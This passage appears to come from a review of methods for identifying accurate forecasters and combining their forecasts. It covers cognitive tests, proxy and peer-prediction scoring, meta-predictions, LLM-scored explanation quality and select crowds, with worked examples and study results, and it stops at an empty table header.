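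Scores on tasks testing base-rate use and Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities in line with the evidence) predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. The top 20% of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as superforecasters identified in earlier tournaments. But a third of superforecasters did not score above the 75th percentile, so an organiser who admitted only the top quarter would turn them away.

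Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, used data from the same project to shorten the testing. In a pilot, 170 people recruited on Facebook took the cognitive tests and forecast 15 quantities, such as economic figures. A second study had more than 1,000 participants. Both studies asked for quantiles instead of probabilities of events. For example, a forecaster might say that a price has a 75% chance of staying below 100. If the price ends at 110, the penalty is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points, and if it ends at 90, the penalty is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points.

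Their method treats each cognitive test as one question in an item response model. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a person's expected score on a test is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^−(β + αθ)),

where θ is the person's proficiency, β is how easy the test is and α is how sharply scores rise with proficiency. Take an easy test with β = 2 and α = 1. People two standard deviations below average should score 0.50 and people one below should score 0.73, so the test separates them well. People one and two standard deviations above average should score 0.95 and 0.98, which is almost the same. A hard test with β = −2 does the reverse. A computer can therefore give each person the test that will reveal most about someone at their estimated level, and stop early.

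Merkle and colleagues found that scores from the selected tests were highly related to forecasting accuracy in the second group. They assume that one number describes each person's proficiency, which they concede is surely wrong. They keep the assumption because they want a single score that predicts accuracy, and because estimating several abilities at once would make each estimate noisier. An organiser whose panel forecasts yes-or-no events also has to assume that skill with quantiles carries over to those events.

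### Credentials and confidence

Credentials are the easiest trait to check but among the least useful. Better-educated volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition were slightly more accurate (0.13), but an advanced degree made no difference in the Good Judgment Project. The h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite a scientist's papers, had a correlation with accuracy of 0.00 in forecasts of clinical trials and 0.15 in another set of life-science forecasts. Physicians who worked on a trial predicted its results slightly worse than outside observers, though the difference was not significant. Tetlock's more famous experts, whom governments, businesses and the media consulted often, were more overconfident (0.33).

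In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran an experiment on how 15 incentives, some of them financial, affected people's effort on a simple task. Before publishing the results, they asked 208 academic experts to forecast them, along with PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and online workers. Experts with more citations, higher rank or more relevant experience were no more accurate than other experts. The experts as a group made smaller errors than the nonexperts but were no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective.

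DellaVigna and Pope found that confidence and effort predicted accuracy somewhat, especially among nonexperts. By combining these measures with ability shown on the task itself, they picked out nonexperts who beat the experts on other forecasts. In other studies, confidence has predicted accuracy poorly. In the Good Judgment Project, self-rated expertise had a correlation of 0.00 with accuracy, although people rated themselves very consistently from one set of questions to another. In the second set of life-science forecasts, more confident people were less accurate (a correlation of −0.20).

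A bold first forecast is a better sign of useful confidence. Forecasters whose first forecasts were further from 50% were somewhat more accurate and better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. Their calibration was hardly any worse.

### Activity and updating

People who update often and in small steps tend to be more accurate. Both habits are stable. Update frequency on one half of a person's questions correlated at 0.98 with frequency on the other half, and update size correlated at 0.75.

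Part of the link between updating and accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project's daily scoring, which rewards people who follow the news. An organiser who collects all forecasts on the same day doesn't benefit from that diligence. However, in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, small updates also correlated at 0.13 with how well people's first forecasts did against the running median, as did accuracy in the previous season. Small updates therefore seem to reflect judgment as well as diligence.

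In the Good Judgment data, forecasters who answered many questions tended to be less accurate (−0.25), while those who spent more time on the platform tended to be more accurate (0.30). This is compatible with SAGE's finding that the number of forecasts was a good early guide to accuracy, because a count of forecasts includes updates and a count of questions does not. Someone who makes five forecasts on each of ten questions has made as many forecasts as someone who makes one on each of fifty, but the first pattern is a better sign of accuracy.

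People who completed optional training were also more accurate (0.21), and researchers concluded from experiments that the training itself caused most of this difference. If so, an organiser would gain more by training everyone than by favouring those who volunteer for it.

Several of these traits reflect the same underlying qualities, so Atanasov and Himmelstein put them into one regression that drops any predictor that adds too little. Before any questions had resolved, the model gave the most weight to how close people's first forecasts were to their peers' consensus, followed by how bold those forecasts were and people's updating habits. Reasoning tests got very little weight, and knowledge quizzes, open-mindedness, degrees and self-ratings dropped out. Once half the questions had resolved, reasoning tests dropped out too. Tests are useful mainly in the first weeks, before people have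 made dozens of forecasts.

### The quality of written reasons

Many panels ask forecasters to explain their forecasts, and the explanations give some indication of who is accurate. Studies in the Atanasov and Himmelstein review found that accurate forecasters were more likely to compare the event with similar past cases (0.18 to 0.32) and to weigh opposing considerations (0.20 to 0.28).

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, by Karvetski and colleagues, uses a language model to look for many such features at once. The researchers described 60 reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. They expected some, such as using statistics from past cases, to accompany accurate forecasts, and others, such as relying on gut feeling, to accompany inaccurate ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project, rating each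 pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The scoring cost about $400. The researchers used a regression to combine the scores into a single composite, which they tested on explanations they had not used to fit the regression.

The composite had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, against 0.06 for a composite from older methods, which mostly count words and phrases. For forecasters who had explained at least ten forecasts in a season, the correlation between their average markers and their accuracy was 0.51, against 0.39 for the older methods. The correlations are higher for these forecasters than for individual forecasts because luck largely averages out. The patterns that counted most against a forecaster were oversimplifying, giving reasons that did not match the forecast, and ignoring similar past events.

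| Indicator | Correlation with forecasters' accuracy in the current season |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 |
| Small updates | 0.57 |
| Marker composite | 0.55 |
| Forecasts per question | 0.52 |
| Length of explanations | 0.30 |

The table gives averages over three pairs of seasons. All the figures are high, partly because the accuracy measure includes participation. Past accuracy was the best predictor, but the markers did nearly as well as update size and don't require anyone to revise a forecast.

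The markers identify weak forecasters better than they identify the best ones. The researchers sorted individual forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Accuracy relative to the running median rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third, but by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. Accuracy measured per forecaster kept improving further up the scale, but the largest gains were still in the bottom third.

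Human readers did worse than the markers at judging individual explanations. Other forecasters had rated the usefulness of 5,190 explanations, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the markers. The raters rated long explanations too highly. The square root of an explanation's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with its rating but almost none with accuracy. They also barely penalised extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign in the researchers' regression. The comparison favours the language model, though, because it was given the forecaster's probability and the human raters were not. For forecasters overall, the gap was smaller (0.50 for the markers, 0.40 for the human ratings) and not statistically significant.

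A language model might also recognise events from 2011 to 2015 and rate explanations higher if they turned out to be right. To check this, the researchers applied the composite, without refitting it, to an experiment whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so memory of the outcomes cannot explain most of the signal. Human ratings did better than the composite on single forecasts this time (0.19) but worse on forecasters (0.33).

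These are correlations, and forecasters who know which markers the model scores could learn to write explanations that score well without forecasting any better. The risk is smaller if the organiser does not reward people for their marker scores.

### Whether these traits improve a combined forecast

A trait that predicts accuracy may still improve the combined forecast very little. Suppose ten forecasters make independent errors around the true probability, five with an error variance of 0.04 and five with 0.06. An organiser who knew which forecasters were in each group could use ideal weights to get an error variance 4% lower than that of the simple average. If the organiser instead knows only a trait that puts each person in the right group 60% of the time, the correlation between trait and group is 0.20. People whom the trait marks as better then have an average error variance of 0.048,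 and the others 0.052, so the best weights reduce the error variance of the combined forecast by only 0.16%. In this example the gain is proportional to the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.20 gives one twenty-fifth of the gain from perfect knowledge.

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, tested many such weights on real forecasts. They compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, with the mean and the median as baselines. In two of their three datasets, each group member privately gave a lower bound, a best estimate and an upper bound, saw the others' estimates and reasons, discussed them, and then estimated again.

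| Dataset | Participants | Events | Forecasts per event | Rules compared | Range of Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether published findings in social science would replicate | 25 | 25 | 25 | 21 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Geopolitical events, discussion groups | 150 | 155 | 6 to 48 | 15 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Geopolitical events, Good Judgment Project | 4,844 | 304 | 10, drawn at random | 6 | 0.06 to 0.08 |

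(Hanea and colleagues describe a Brier scale from 0 to 1, but their formula is the doubled version.)

Most of the rules were weighted averages that gave people more weight for some feature of their answers. One favoured forecasters with narrow ranges between their bounds. If weights are inversely proportional to width, a best estimate of 0.7 with a range of 0.6 to 0.8 gets three times the weight of an estimate of 0.4 with a range of 0.2 to 0.8, and the combined forecast is 0.625 instead of the unweighted 0.55. Other rules favoured people who changed their minds after discussion, gave more precise numbers such as 0.63, wrote longer comments, offered more distinct reasons, said they understood the question, or did well on a quiz about statistics and research methods.

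Most rules did slightly better than the mean and the median. On the replication claims, four of the five rules with the best Brier scores used the width of people's ranges in some way. Weighting by the number of distinct reasons had a poor Brier score, even though participants who gave more reasons were more accurate on average in the same data. Hanea and colleagues suspect that people at the workshop discussed their reasons without writing them all down.

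The differences are also small compared with the noise. With 25 claims, if two rules typically give forecasts 0.1 apart, the gap between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of up to about 0.02 from chance. The best and worst of the 21 rules were 0.04 apart, and the best will look good partly through luck. Hanea and colleagues called none of the differences significant and doubted that better forecasts would justify the extra work of giving people a quiz.

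The method that most consistently performed best ignored differences between forecasters and simply extremized their average. On the replication claims, this turned an average of 0.6 into 0.77 and an average of 0.7 into 0.94, roughly the same as multiplying the log-odds by three. However, the researchers chose the strength of the adjustment using the outcomes of the same events, an advantage no organiser would have in practice. The method also worked because the simple average was on the right side of 0.5 for more than 84% of events. On a set of questions where the crowd was often wrong, extremizing would make the errors worse.

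Traits may help more when some members barely try. Suppose the weaker five of the ten forecasters have an error variance of 0.20 instead of 0.06. A trait with a correlation of 0.20 would then reduce the error by about 2%, and one with a correlation of 0.50 by about 11%. The markers also work best in such groups, since they identify the weakest forecasters most reliably. When Karvetski and colleagues kept only the forecasters with the best marker scores, some combined forecasts improved, although the median was harder to beat than the mean.

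## Judging forecasters by comparison with their peers

Among the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, the best early sign of accuracy was how close a person's first forecasts were to the consensus, the crowd's combined forecast before the outcome is known. An organiser can measure this as soon as several people have answered a question, so it is most useful when outcomes are far off. For a public tournament on existential risk, with questions that run for up to a hundred years, Atanasov and Himmelstein expect comparisons with peers to be the most informative kind of skill measure.

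### Distance from the consensus

Proxy scoring puts the consensus c where the Brier score has the outcome:

proxy score = (p − c)².

A forecast of 0.2 against a consensus of 0.7 has a proxy score of 0.25. The closely related expected Brier score averages the forecaster's two possible Brier scores, weighted by the consensus probability of each outcome, which here gives 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.46. It exceeds the proxy score by c(1 − c), where c is the consensus, or 0.21 in this case. This difference depends only on the consensus, so the two measures rank people identically when they answer the same questions at the same time.

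The consensus can stand in for the outcome because it is usually less noisy. If an event has a true probability of 0.7 and two people forecast 0.65 and 0.4, the second person gets the better Brier score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. With proxy scores, the second person scores better only if the consensus is below 0.525. A few questions may therefore be enough to tell the two apart, provided the consensus is usually near the true probability.

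Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, proved that this squared distance is a proper score exactly when the consensus is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average. A simple average that is too cautious is biased, so people who stay near 0.5 score better than they should. To correct this, they extremized the average by doubling its log-odds, which turns 0.7 into 0.84. They tested the scores on 426 Good Judgment Project forecasters and 98 questions, using only forecasts from each question's first week. In about 65% of pairs, the forecaster with the better proxy score over 30 questions was later more accurate, which is the rate a correlation of about 0.45 would produce.

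In an open tournament, some of this could be due to when people chose to forecast. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho removed that possibility by asking everyone about the same events in five waves, three weeks apart. The 175 people who took part in every wave forecast 11 events, including the 2020 US presidential election and the price of Bitcoin. The researchers split the events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. On average, proxy scores on one group correlated at 0.44 with accuracy on the other, almost as high as the correlation for actual Brier scores.

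Atanasov and Himmelstein found a higher figure, 0.60, in their Good Judgment data, or 0.52 with first forecasts only. The figure for past accuracy was about 0.75. Proxy scores remained useful even after half the questions had resolved, because an organiser can also compute them on questions still open. In a regression that included past accuracy, the largest weight was still on how close people's first forecasts on the open questions were to the consensus.

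Using proxy scores to choose a panel helps less than these correlations suggest. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho ranked people by their expected Brier scores in earlier waves, then compared the combined forecasts of the top-ranked people with those of randomly chosen groups. The top-ranked person was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group, but no selected group clearly beat the large random groups. Selection helped mainly by screening out people who made large errors, and averaging over more people also reduces the effect of such errors. The published version, *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (2023), likewise presents small selected groups as approximating much larger crowds.

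Selected groups fail to beat large crowds partly because averaging reduces error more when the forecasts differ more. People near the consensus have smaller individual errors, but their forecasts also differ less from one another. Selecting them is still worthwhile if an organiser can pay only five forecasters instead of fifty.

### Similarity and peer prediction

Similarity scoring is cruder than proxy scoring. It turns each probability into a yes (above 0.5) or a no (below 0.5) and counts how often a person's answers match other people's. If the person is right with probability s, and everyone else is right with probability a and makes independent errors, the expected rate of agreement is

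sa + (1 − s)(1 − a).

When others are right 70% of the time, someone who is right 80% of the time agrees with them 62% of the time, and someone who is right 60% of the time agrees with them 54% of the time. More accurate people therefore agree with others more often. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, found this pattern in cancer diagnoses, geopolitical forecasts and general knowledge answers. The rank correlations between similarity and accuracy ran from 0.56 to 0.84, but similarity and accuracy were measured on the same questions, so an organiser should expect lower correlations on new ones.

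Counting agreement can reward people who know nothing. If 90% of events don't happen, a person who always says no will usually agree with good forecasters. Peer prediction methods, designed to reward honest answers that nobody can check, correct for agreement by chance. One compares how often two people both say yes with how often they would if their answers were unrelated. If each says yes to half the questions and both say yes to 40%, the excess is 0.40 − (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.15. For someone who always says no, the excess is zero.

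Surrogate scoring instead tries to estimate the Brier score itself. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), by Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen, describes the method. It draws a provisional outcome at random, using the peers' average forecast as the probability of a yes, and then corrects the score for how often such draws are wrong. Suppose they are wrong 20% of the time whether or not the event happens. After the correction, a forecast of 0.8 scores −0.16 if the draw is yes and 0.84 if it is no. If the event happens, the expected score is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04, which equals the forecast's Brier score, (1 − 0.8)². The organiser has to estimate the error rates from patterns across many questions.

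In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, the same three researchers, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), used 14 datasets to test five peer prediction scores, including proxy and surrogate scores, as ways of choosing whose forecasts to combine. For each question they kept the 10 people with the best scores, or a tenth of the panel if that was more. They either took the mean of those people's forecasts or averaged their log-odds and doubled the result. The table gives average Brier scores, halved from the 0 to 2 scale, for the peer prediction score that did best overall.

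| Source of the datasets | Forecasters per dataset | How often the majority was right | Mean of everyone | Everyone, extremized | Mean of those selected | Those selected, extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4) | 948 to 3,086 | 90% to 96% | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3) | 87 to 551 | 86% to 92% | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
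| MIT studies (7) | 20 to 51 | 58% to 76% | 0.205 | 0.263 | 0.160 | 0.188 |

Over all 14 datasets, the selected forecasters' mean forecast scored between 0.111 and 0.115, depending on which of five peer prediction scores was used to select them, against 0.145 for the simple average. The differences among the five were not significant. In one Good Judgment dataset, choosing people by peer prediction worked as well as choosing them with hindsight by their true Brier scores.

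The simple average is a weak baseline for the Good Judgment data. Extremizing everyone's forecasts halved its error without identifying good forecasters, and selecting forecasters without extremizing did no better. Doing both reduced the error a little further. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, extremizing everyone's forecasts worked better than selecting forecasters. Wang, Liu and Chen suggest that peer prediction helped little there because each person had answered only about 30 yes-or-no questions, compared with 40 to 90 elsewhere.

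Selection had a clearer advantage in the MIT data, where the majority was often wrong and extremizing made the forecasts worse. But three of the seven datasets accounted for nearly all of the gain. In another, the selected forecasters did worse than the whole panel (0.268 against 0.237).

### Informed dissenters and shared errors

The main objection to all these measures is that agreement is not the same as accuracy. If nine people forecast 0.2 because they have read the same news, and a tenth, who knows that the parties have already signed a deal, forecasts 0.9, the consensus is 0.27. The tenth person's proxy score is about 0.40, against 0.005 for each of the others. If this happens on one question in ten, it worsens the dissenter's average score as much as being 0.2 away from the consensus on every question would.

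Shared errors cause the opposite problem. Suppose six members of a panel of ten copy their answers from a pundit who is right 60% of the time, and the other four work independently and are each right 70% of the time. The copiers agree with the rest of the panel about 80% of the time on average, and the independent members only 55%. Similarity scoring would rank all six copiers above the four better forecasters. Peer prediction methods do not solve this, because they assume people's answers are related only through the truth. Wang, Liu and Chen advise caution when forecasters discuss the questions before answering, or are machine predictors trained on similar data with similar methods.

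How much the objection matters depends on how often the majority is right. Under the agreement formula, if other people are right only 40% of the time, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time agrees with them 44% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees 48% of the time. The less accurate forecaster therefore ranks higher. When the majority is right on nine questions out of ten, as in the Good Judgment data, an informed dissenter loses a little on a few questions and can recover the loss on the rest.

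Whether to use expected Brier scores also depends on what the organiser wants. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho found that these scores separated poor forecasters from average ones better than they separated good ones from the best. An organiser who only wants to drop careless members therefore loses little by using them, but they may exclude the rare person with better information than everyone else. Contribution scores reward people for being right when they disagree with the crowd, but can only be calculated once outcomes are known.

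Paying forecasters for agreeing with one another also risks encouraging them to copy the consensus if they can see it. Even if they can't, they may earn more by guessing what others will say than by reporting what they believe. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the evidence on whether it causes problems in practice as mixed.

### Asking forecasters to predict the crowd

Some methods try to find informed dissenters by also asking everyone what they think other people will say. A person who knows something that others don't should expect others to answer differently.

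Meta-probability weighting, from Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, gives each forecaster a weight in proportion to the gap between their own forecast p and the average m that they predict for the others:

weight = |p − m| / sum of everyone's gaps.

| Forecaster | Own forecast | Predicted average of the others | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
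| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The combined forecast is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775, compared with a simple average of 0.6. In the model behind the method, everyone starts from the same prior probability and then receives private information, which is more informative for experts than for novices. Each person's weight is proportional to how far that information moved them from the prior, so experts get more weight on average, though not on every question.

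The method cannot check whether the private information is any good. If a fourth person says 0.05 on a hunch and predicts that others will average 0.5, this person has the largest gap, and the combined forecast falls from 0.775 to 0.39. The simple average falls only from 0.6 to 0.46.

Martinie and colleagues tested the method on 500 true-or-false statements from US school science, in five levels of difficulty. They analysed answers from 459 online workers, who each judged 100 statements. After extremizing, the method beat the extremized simple average by 6.23 points on a scale from 0 to 100, equivalent to 0.062 on the Brier score. Its advantage was not significant on the easiest statements, where most people knew the answer, and reached about 9 points on the hardest. It also beat minimal pivoting by 3.43 points. Minimal pivoting shifts the simple average away from the average that people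 predicted.

These statements already had answers that some participants knew, whereas a forecast may concern something nobody knows yet. When Martinie and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of college basketball games, it did not differ significantly from the extremized simple average, perhaps because the group contained no experts.

The surprisingly popular method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, uses the same second question to choose between answers. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Most people wrongly say east. Suppose 30% say west and expect 15% of people to agree, while the other 70% expect 10% to say west. West is then more popular than the average prediction of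 11.5%, so the method selects it. Prelec told MIT that the method finds the right answer when the crowd holds enough information to determine it.

Rutchick and colleagues ran three preregistered tests on future events. Participants predicted winners, rated their confidence and estimated how many others would agree with them. The table compares the percentage of correct predictions with that of FiveThirtyEight, a website that used statistical models.

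| Events and participants | Majority vote | Vote weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, all students | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| Same games, top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| 110 US election races in 2018, everyone | 79.1 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| Same races, self-declared experts | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 86.4 |
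| Same races, best scorers on a politics quiz | 79.5 | 80.0 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
| 465 professional basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

The surprisingly popular method did best of the three voting rules whenever the participants had shown that they knew the subject. It beat the majority vote by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games, counting ties as half. Rutchick and colleagues say their statistical tests on the election races had very little power to detect such differences.

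The method did worst among the 32 people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, getting nine fewer races right than with the whole sample. Only six of the football participants rated themselves that highly, too few for a meaningful test. However, an earlier study of the 2017 football season by Lee and colleagues found that the method worked better among self-declared experts, where it beat many media pundits but still lost to their majority vote.

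In the football predictions, the choice of participants mattered more than the choice of voting rule. Restricting the panel to the top fifth on the quiz made the majority vote about five percentage points more accurate, and using the surprisingly popular method on their answers instead added about one more. In the election test, selecting people by quiz score barely changed the majority vote's accuracy, perhaps because the quiz could not distinguish among the 116 of 309 participants who had perfect scores.

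## Averaging only the best forecasters

The simplest way to use forecasters' scores, whether they come from resolved questions, a test or a comparison with peers, is to leave some people out. The top-k rule ranks the forecasters and averages the forecasts of the best k, giving each of them a weight of 1/k and everyone else zero. Keeping one person means relying on the apparent best, while keeping everyone gives the simple average. Researchers call a group between these extremes a select crowd.

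Choosing a group of forecasters requires less precise information than setting a weight for each one, and choosing one member of a group of ten badly affects only a tenth of the combined forecast.

### Skill against numbers

Dropping people raises the average skill of those who remain but leaves fewer errors to cancel out. For k unbiased and equally good forecasters, the squared error of their average, measured around the true probability, is

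v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k,

where v is each person's error variance and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. (The average adds up k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of rv, then divides by k².) If the errors are independent, the result is v/k. If they are positively correlated, the error never falls below rv, however many people join.

Suppose r is 0.3 and a panel of fifty has an average v of 0.10. Under the formula, the error of the panel's average forecast is 0.0314, close to the floor of 0.03. If the best five have a v of 0.08, the error of their average is 0.0352, which is worse than the whole panel's. If their v is 0.06, the error is 0.0264, which is better. With a v of 0.08, the organiser would have to keep at least eight people to beat the panel. The table gives the break-even point for other group sizes.

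| People kept out of 50 | Highest v at which they beat the whole panel | How much lower than the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.048 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.059 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.071 | 29% |
| 8 | 0.081 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.085 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.094 | 6% |

The break-even v depends heavily on the correlation. With independent errors, the best five would need a v below 0.01 to beat the panel. With a correlation of 0.6, a v just under 0.09 is enough, because the other 45 people mostly repeat the same mistakes. However, good forecasters may think more alike than the rest of the panel. If the best five have a v of 0.06 but a correlation of 0.4 with one another, their average has an error of 0.0312, and nearly all of the gain disappears.

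The relevant v is the kept group's error variance on future questions, which past scores measure imperfectly. If error variances in a panel of fifty are normally distributed, the five best forecasters are on average 1.7 standard deviations better than the mean. If the five are chosen by a ranking that has a correlation of 0.5 with true skill, that advantage falls to 0.85 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the ranking would need a correlation of at least 0.56 to bring the v of the chosen five down to 0.071. With a standard deviation of 0.01, even a perfect ranking would not bring v that low.

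Gains also look smaller in Brier scores because these include the effect of chance. Going from 0.0314 to 0.0264 cuts the error around the true probability by 16%. If chance adds 0.10 to both scores, as it does for events with a true probability of about 11% or 89%, the Brier score improves by only 4%.

### Evidence from quantities

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), in which Mannes, Soll and Larrick used simulations and 90 datasets and recommended averaging about five knowledgeable judges. In *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, Olsson and Loveday (2015) reported that the best group sizes in that paper were roughly 5 to 13.

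According to an earlier draft, Mannes and colleagues used 40 laboratory datasets, in which nearly 1,400 people estimated quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and forecasts of six US economic indicators from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They ranked people either on the latest question alone or on their whole record, and tried selecting groups of two to ten. When they ranked the economists on their whole record, they gave recent quarters more weight. The table shows absolute error as a share of the average panel member's error, so lower is better.

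| Whose estimates | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's average | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best person on the latest question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best person on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Select crowd, latest question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Select crowd, whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The select crowds, averaged over sizes from two to ten, clearly beat the apparent best person in every comparison. Their advantage over everyone's average was smaller and statistically clear only for economists ranked on the latest quarter. Three economists ranked that way were enough to beat the whole panel. In the laboratory, no group chosen on the latest question beat everyone's average, and groups chosen on the whole record needed seven members to do so.

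Jack Soll, one of the three researchers, describes a similar result in Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*. The ten economists with the best record over the previous five quarters beat the full panel, and adding more people to the ten reduced accuracy. He says the rule is meant for cases where the organiser could ask 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people.

Only some of this carries over to probabilities. Absolute error, the distance between an estimate and the true value, suits quantities because people's errors can fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out. A yes-or-no outcome is 0 or 1, so every forecast lies on the same side of it. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 have absolute errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, which average 0.4. The error of their mean, 0.6, is also 0.4, so on this measure averaging neither helps nor hurts. Absolute error is also not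 proper, since a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 would minimise their expected error by reporting 1. An organiser should therefore rank probability forecasters by Brier scores or skill scores.

A track record of probability forecasts also takes longer to become informative. One estimate of a distance shows whether someone was 5% or 40% out, but the outcome of one event barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.6 from one of 0.7. Ranking people on the latest question worked for the economists, but it would mostly reward luck among probability forecasters. The trade-off between skill and the number of forecasters still applies to probability forecasts, because the formula holds for the squared error of any unbiased estimates.

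### Choosing too few

People who rank forecasters tend to keep too few of them. Mannes and colleagues had 80 students use the forecasts of 11 economists from the *Wall Street Journal* to predict a US interest rate over 24 periods. All the students saw how each economist had done in the previous period, and half also saw cumulative errors. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 chose one economist 80% of the time. Those who could average any subset did better, but they most often chose just two economists.

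Averaging all 11 every time would have given an average error of 0.48 percentage points. Averaging the top two from the previous period would have given 0.51, the top three 0.47 and the top six 0.46. The best group size would have cut the error by only about 4%, and the panel was small. Only 16 of the 80 students beat the average of all 11.

Part of the reason may be that people underestimate averaging. In a separate survey, 96 adults read about five forecasters whose typical errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, and 67 expected the average of the five forecasts to be off by 30. That would be true only if all five always erred in the same direction.

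A statistical procedure can also select too few forecasters. Olsson and Loveday tested the top-k rule on forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment in the United States and the euro zone from 1999 to 2013, with panels of 20 to 58 economists. They ranked the economists by past squared error, tried every group size from two to nine and used the size that had worked best in the past. On average the procedure selected only two or three economists, which Olsson and Loveday consider too few.

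| Record used for the ranking | Squared error relative to the whole panel's | Share of 30 comparisons in which the chosen group won |
|---|---|---|
| Previous quarter | 0.84 | 83% |
| Previous four quarters | 0.84 | 87% |
| Previous eight quarters | 0.91 | 77% |
| All past quarters | 1.01 | 73% |

These gains are probably overstated. As Olsson and Loveday describe the method, it ranks economists on the quarter just before the forecast. In spring, that would mean scoring the winter forecasts of this year's growth against a figure that nobody would know until the following year. It would also mean choosing the economists who came closest to that figure in winter and then testing their spring forecasts against the same figure.

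Conditions also favoured the rule because the economists' errors overlapped heavily. The whole panel's squared error was 79% of the average economist's. In a panel of 40, the formula gives that figure when the correlation between errors is about 0.78, counting any bias that the economists share. At that correlation, the best five need a v only about 5% below the average to beat the whole panel. Overlap may also explain why three economists could beat their panel in the draft by Mannes and colleagues while laboratory groups chosen in the same way could not. Averaging everyone removed 37% of the typical person's error in the laboratory but only 21% among the economists, so dropping people did less harm among the economists.

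### Fantasy soccer

In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014) looked for select crowds in a much larger population. In the Fantasy Premier League, each participant manages an imaginary team of real English soccer players and earns points when they do well. Goldstein and colleagues collected the scores of about 2.5 million managers and all 57 million team choices that a random sample of 100,000 managers made in the 2012/13 season. They focused on the weekly choice of captain, a player whose points count double that week, and took the player chosen by the most managers as the crowd's captain.

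They first checked whether the game involves skill. A regression on managers' past percentile ranks and years of play explained 23% of the variation in their 2012/13 scores. Past rank makes a larger difference to the predicted score when a manager has played longer, because a long record is less likely to be luck. Under the fitted equation, a manager with one earlier season at the 90th percentile should score about 147 points more than one with a season at the 50th. With six earlier seasons at those ranks, the gap grows to about 211 points.

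To avoid choosing managers with hindsight, Goldstein and colleagues fitted a second version of the equation to earlier seasons only and used it to predict the skill of managers who were not in that data. They compared crowds ranging from single managers to tens of thousands and found that smaller, smarter crowds could be identified in advance and beat the larger crowd. Many managers would also have done better by copying someone with a good record.

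This is an out-of-sample test, but it differs from probability forecasting in two ways. A vote records which player a manager prefers but not how confident the manager is. Managers also have budget limits and a reason to pick unpopular players, since a choice that everyone makes cannot move anyone up the rankings. The whole crowd's most popular choice may therefore be a worse prediction than the managers could have given if asked directly.

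### Superforecasters

The largest test with probability forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters in each experimental condition by Brier score or market earnings. They remained superforecasters in later seasons unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the other forecasters.

Atanasov and colleagues compared superforecasters with ordinary participants on 136 questions in the fourth season. Both groups worked in teams in the prediction polls, where members could share information but gave their own forecasts, and traded alone in the prediction markets. The scores in the table are half their values on the 0 to 2 scale.

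| Crowd | People | How the forecasts were combined | Brier score |
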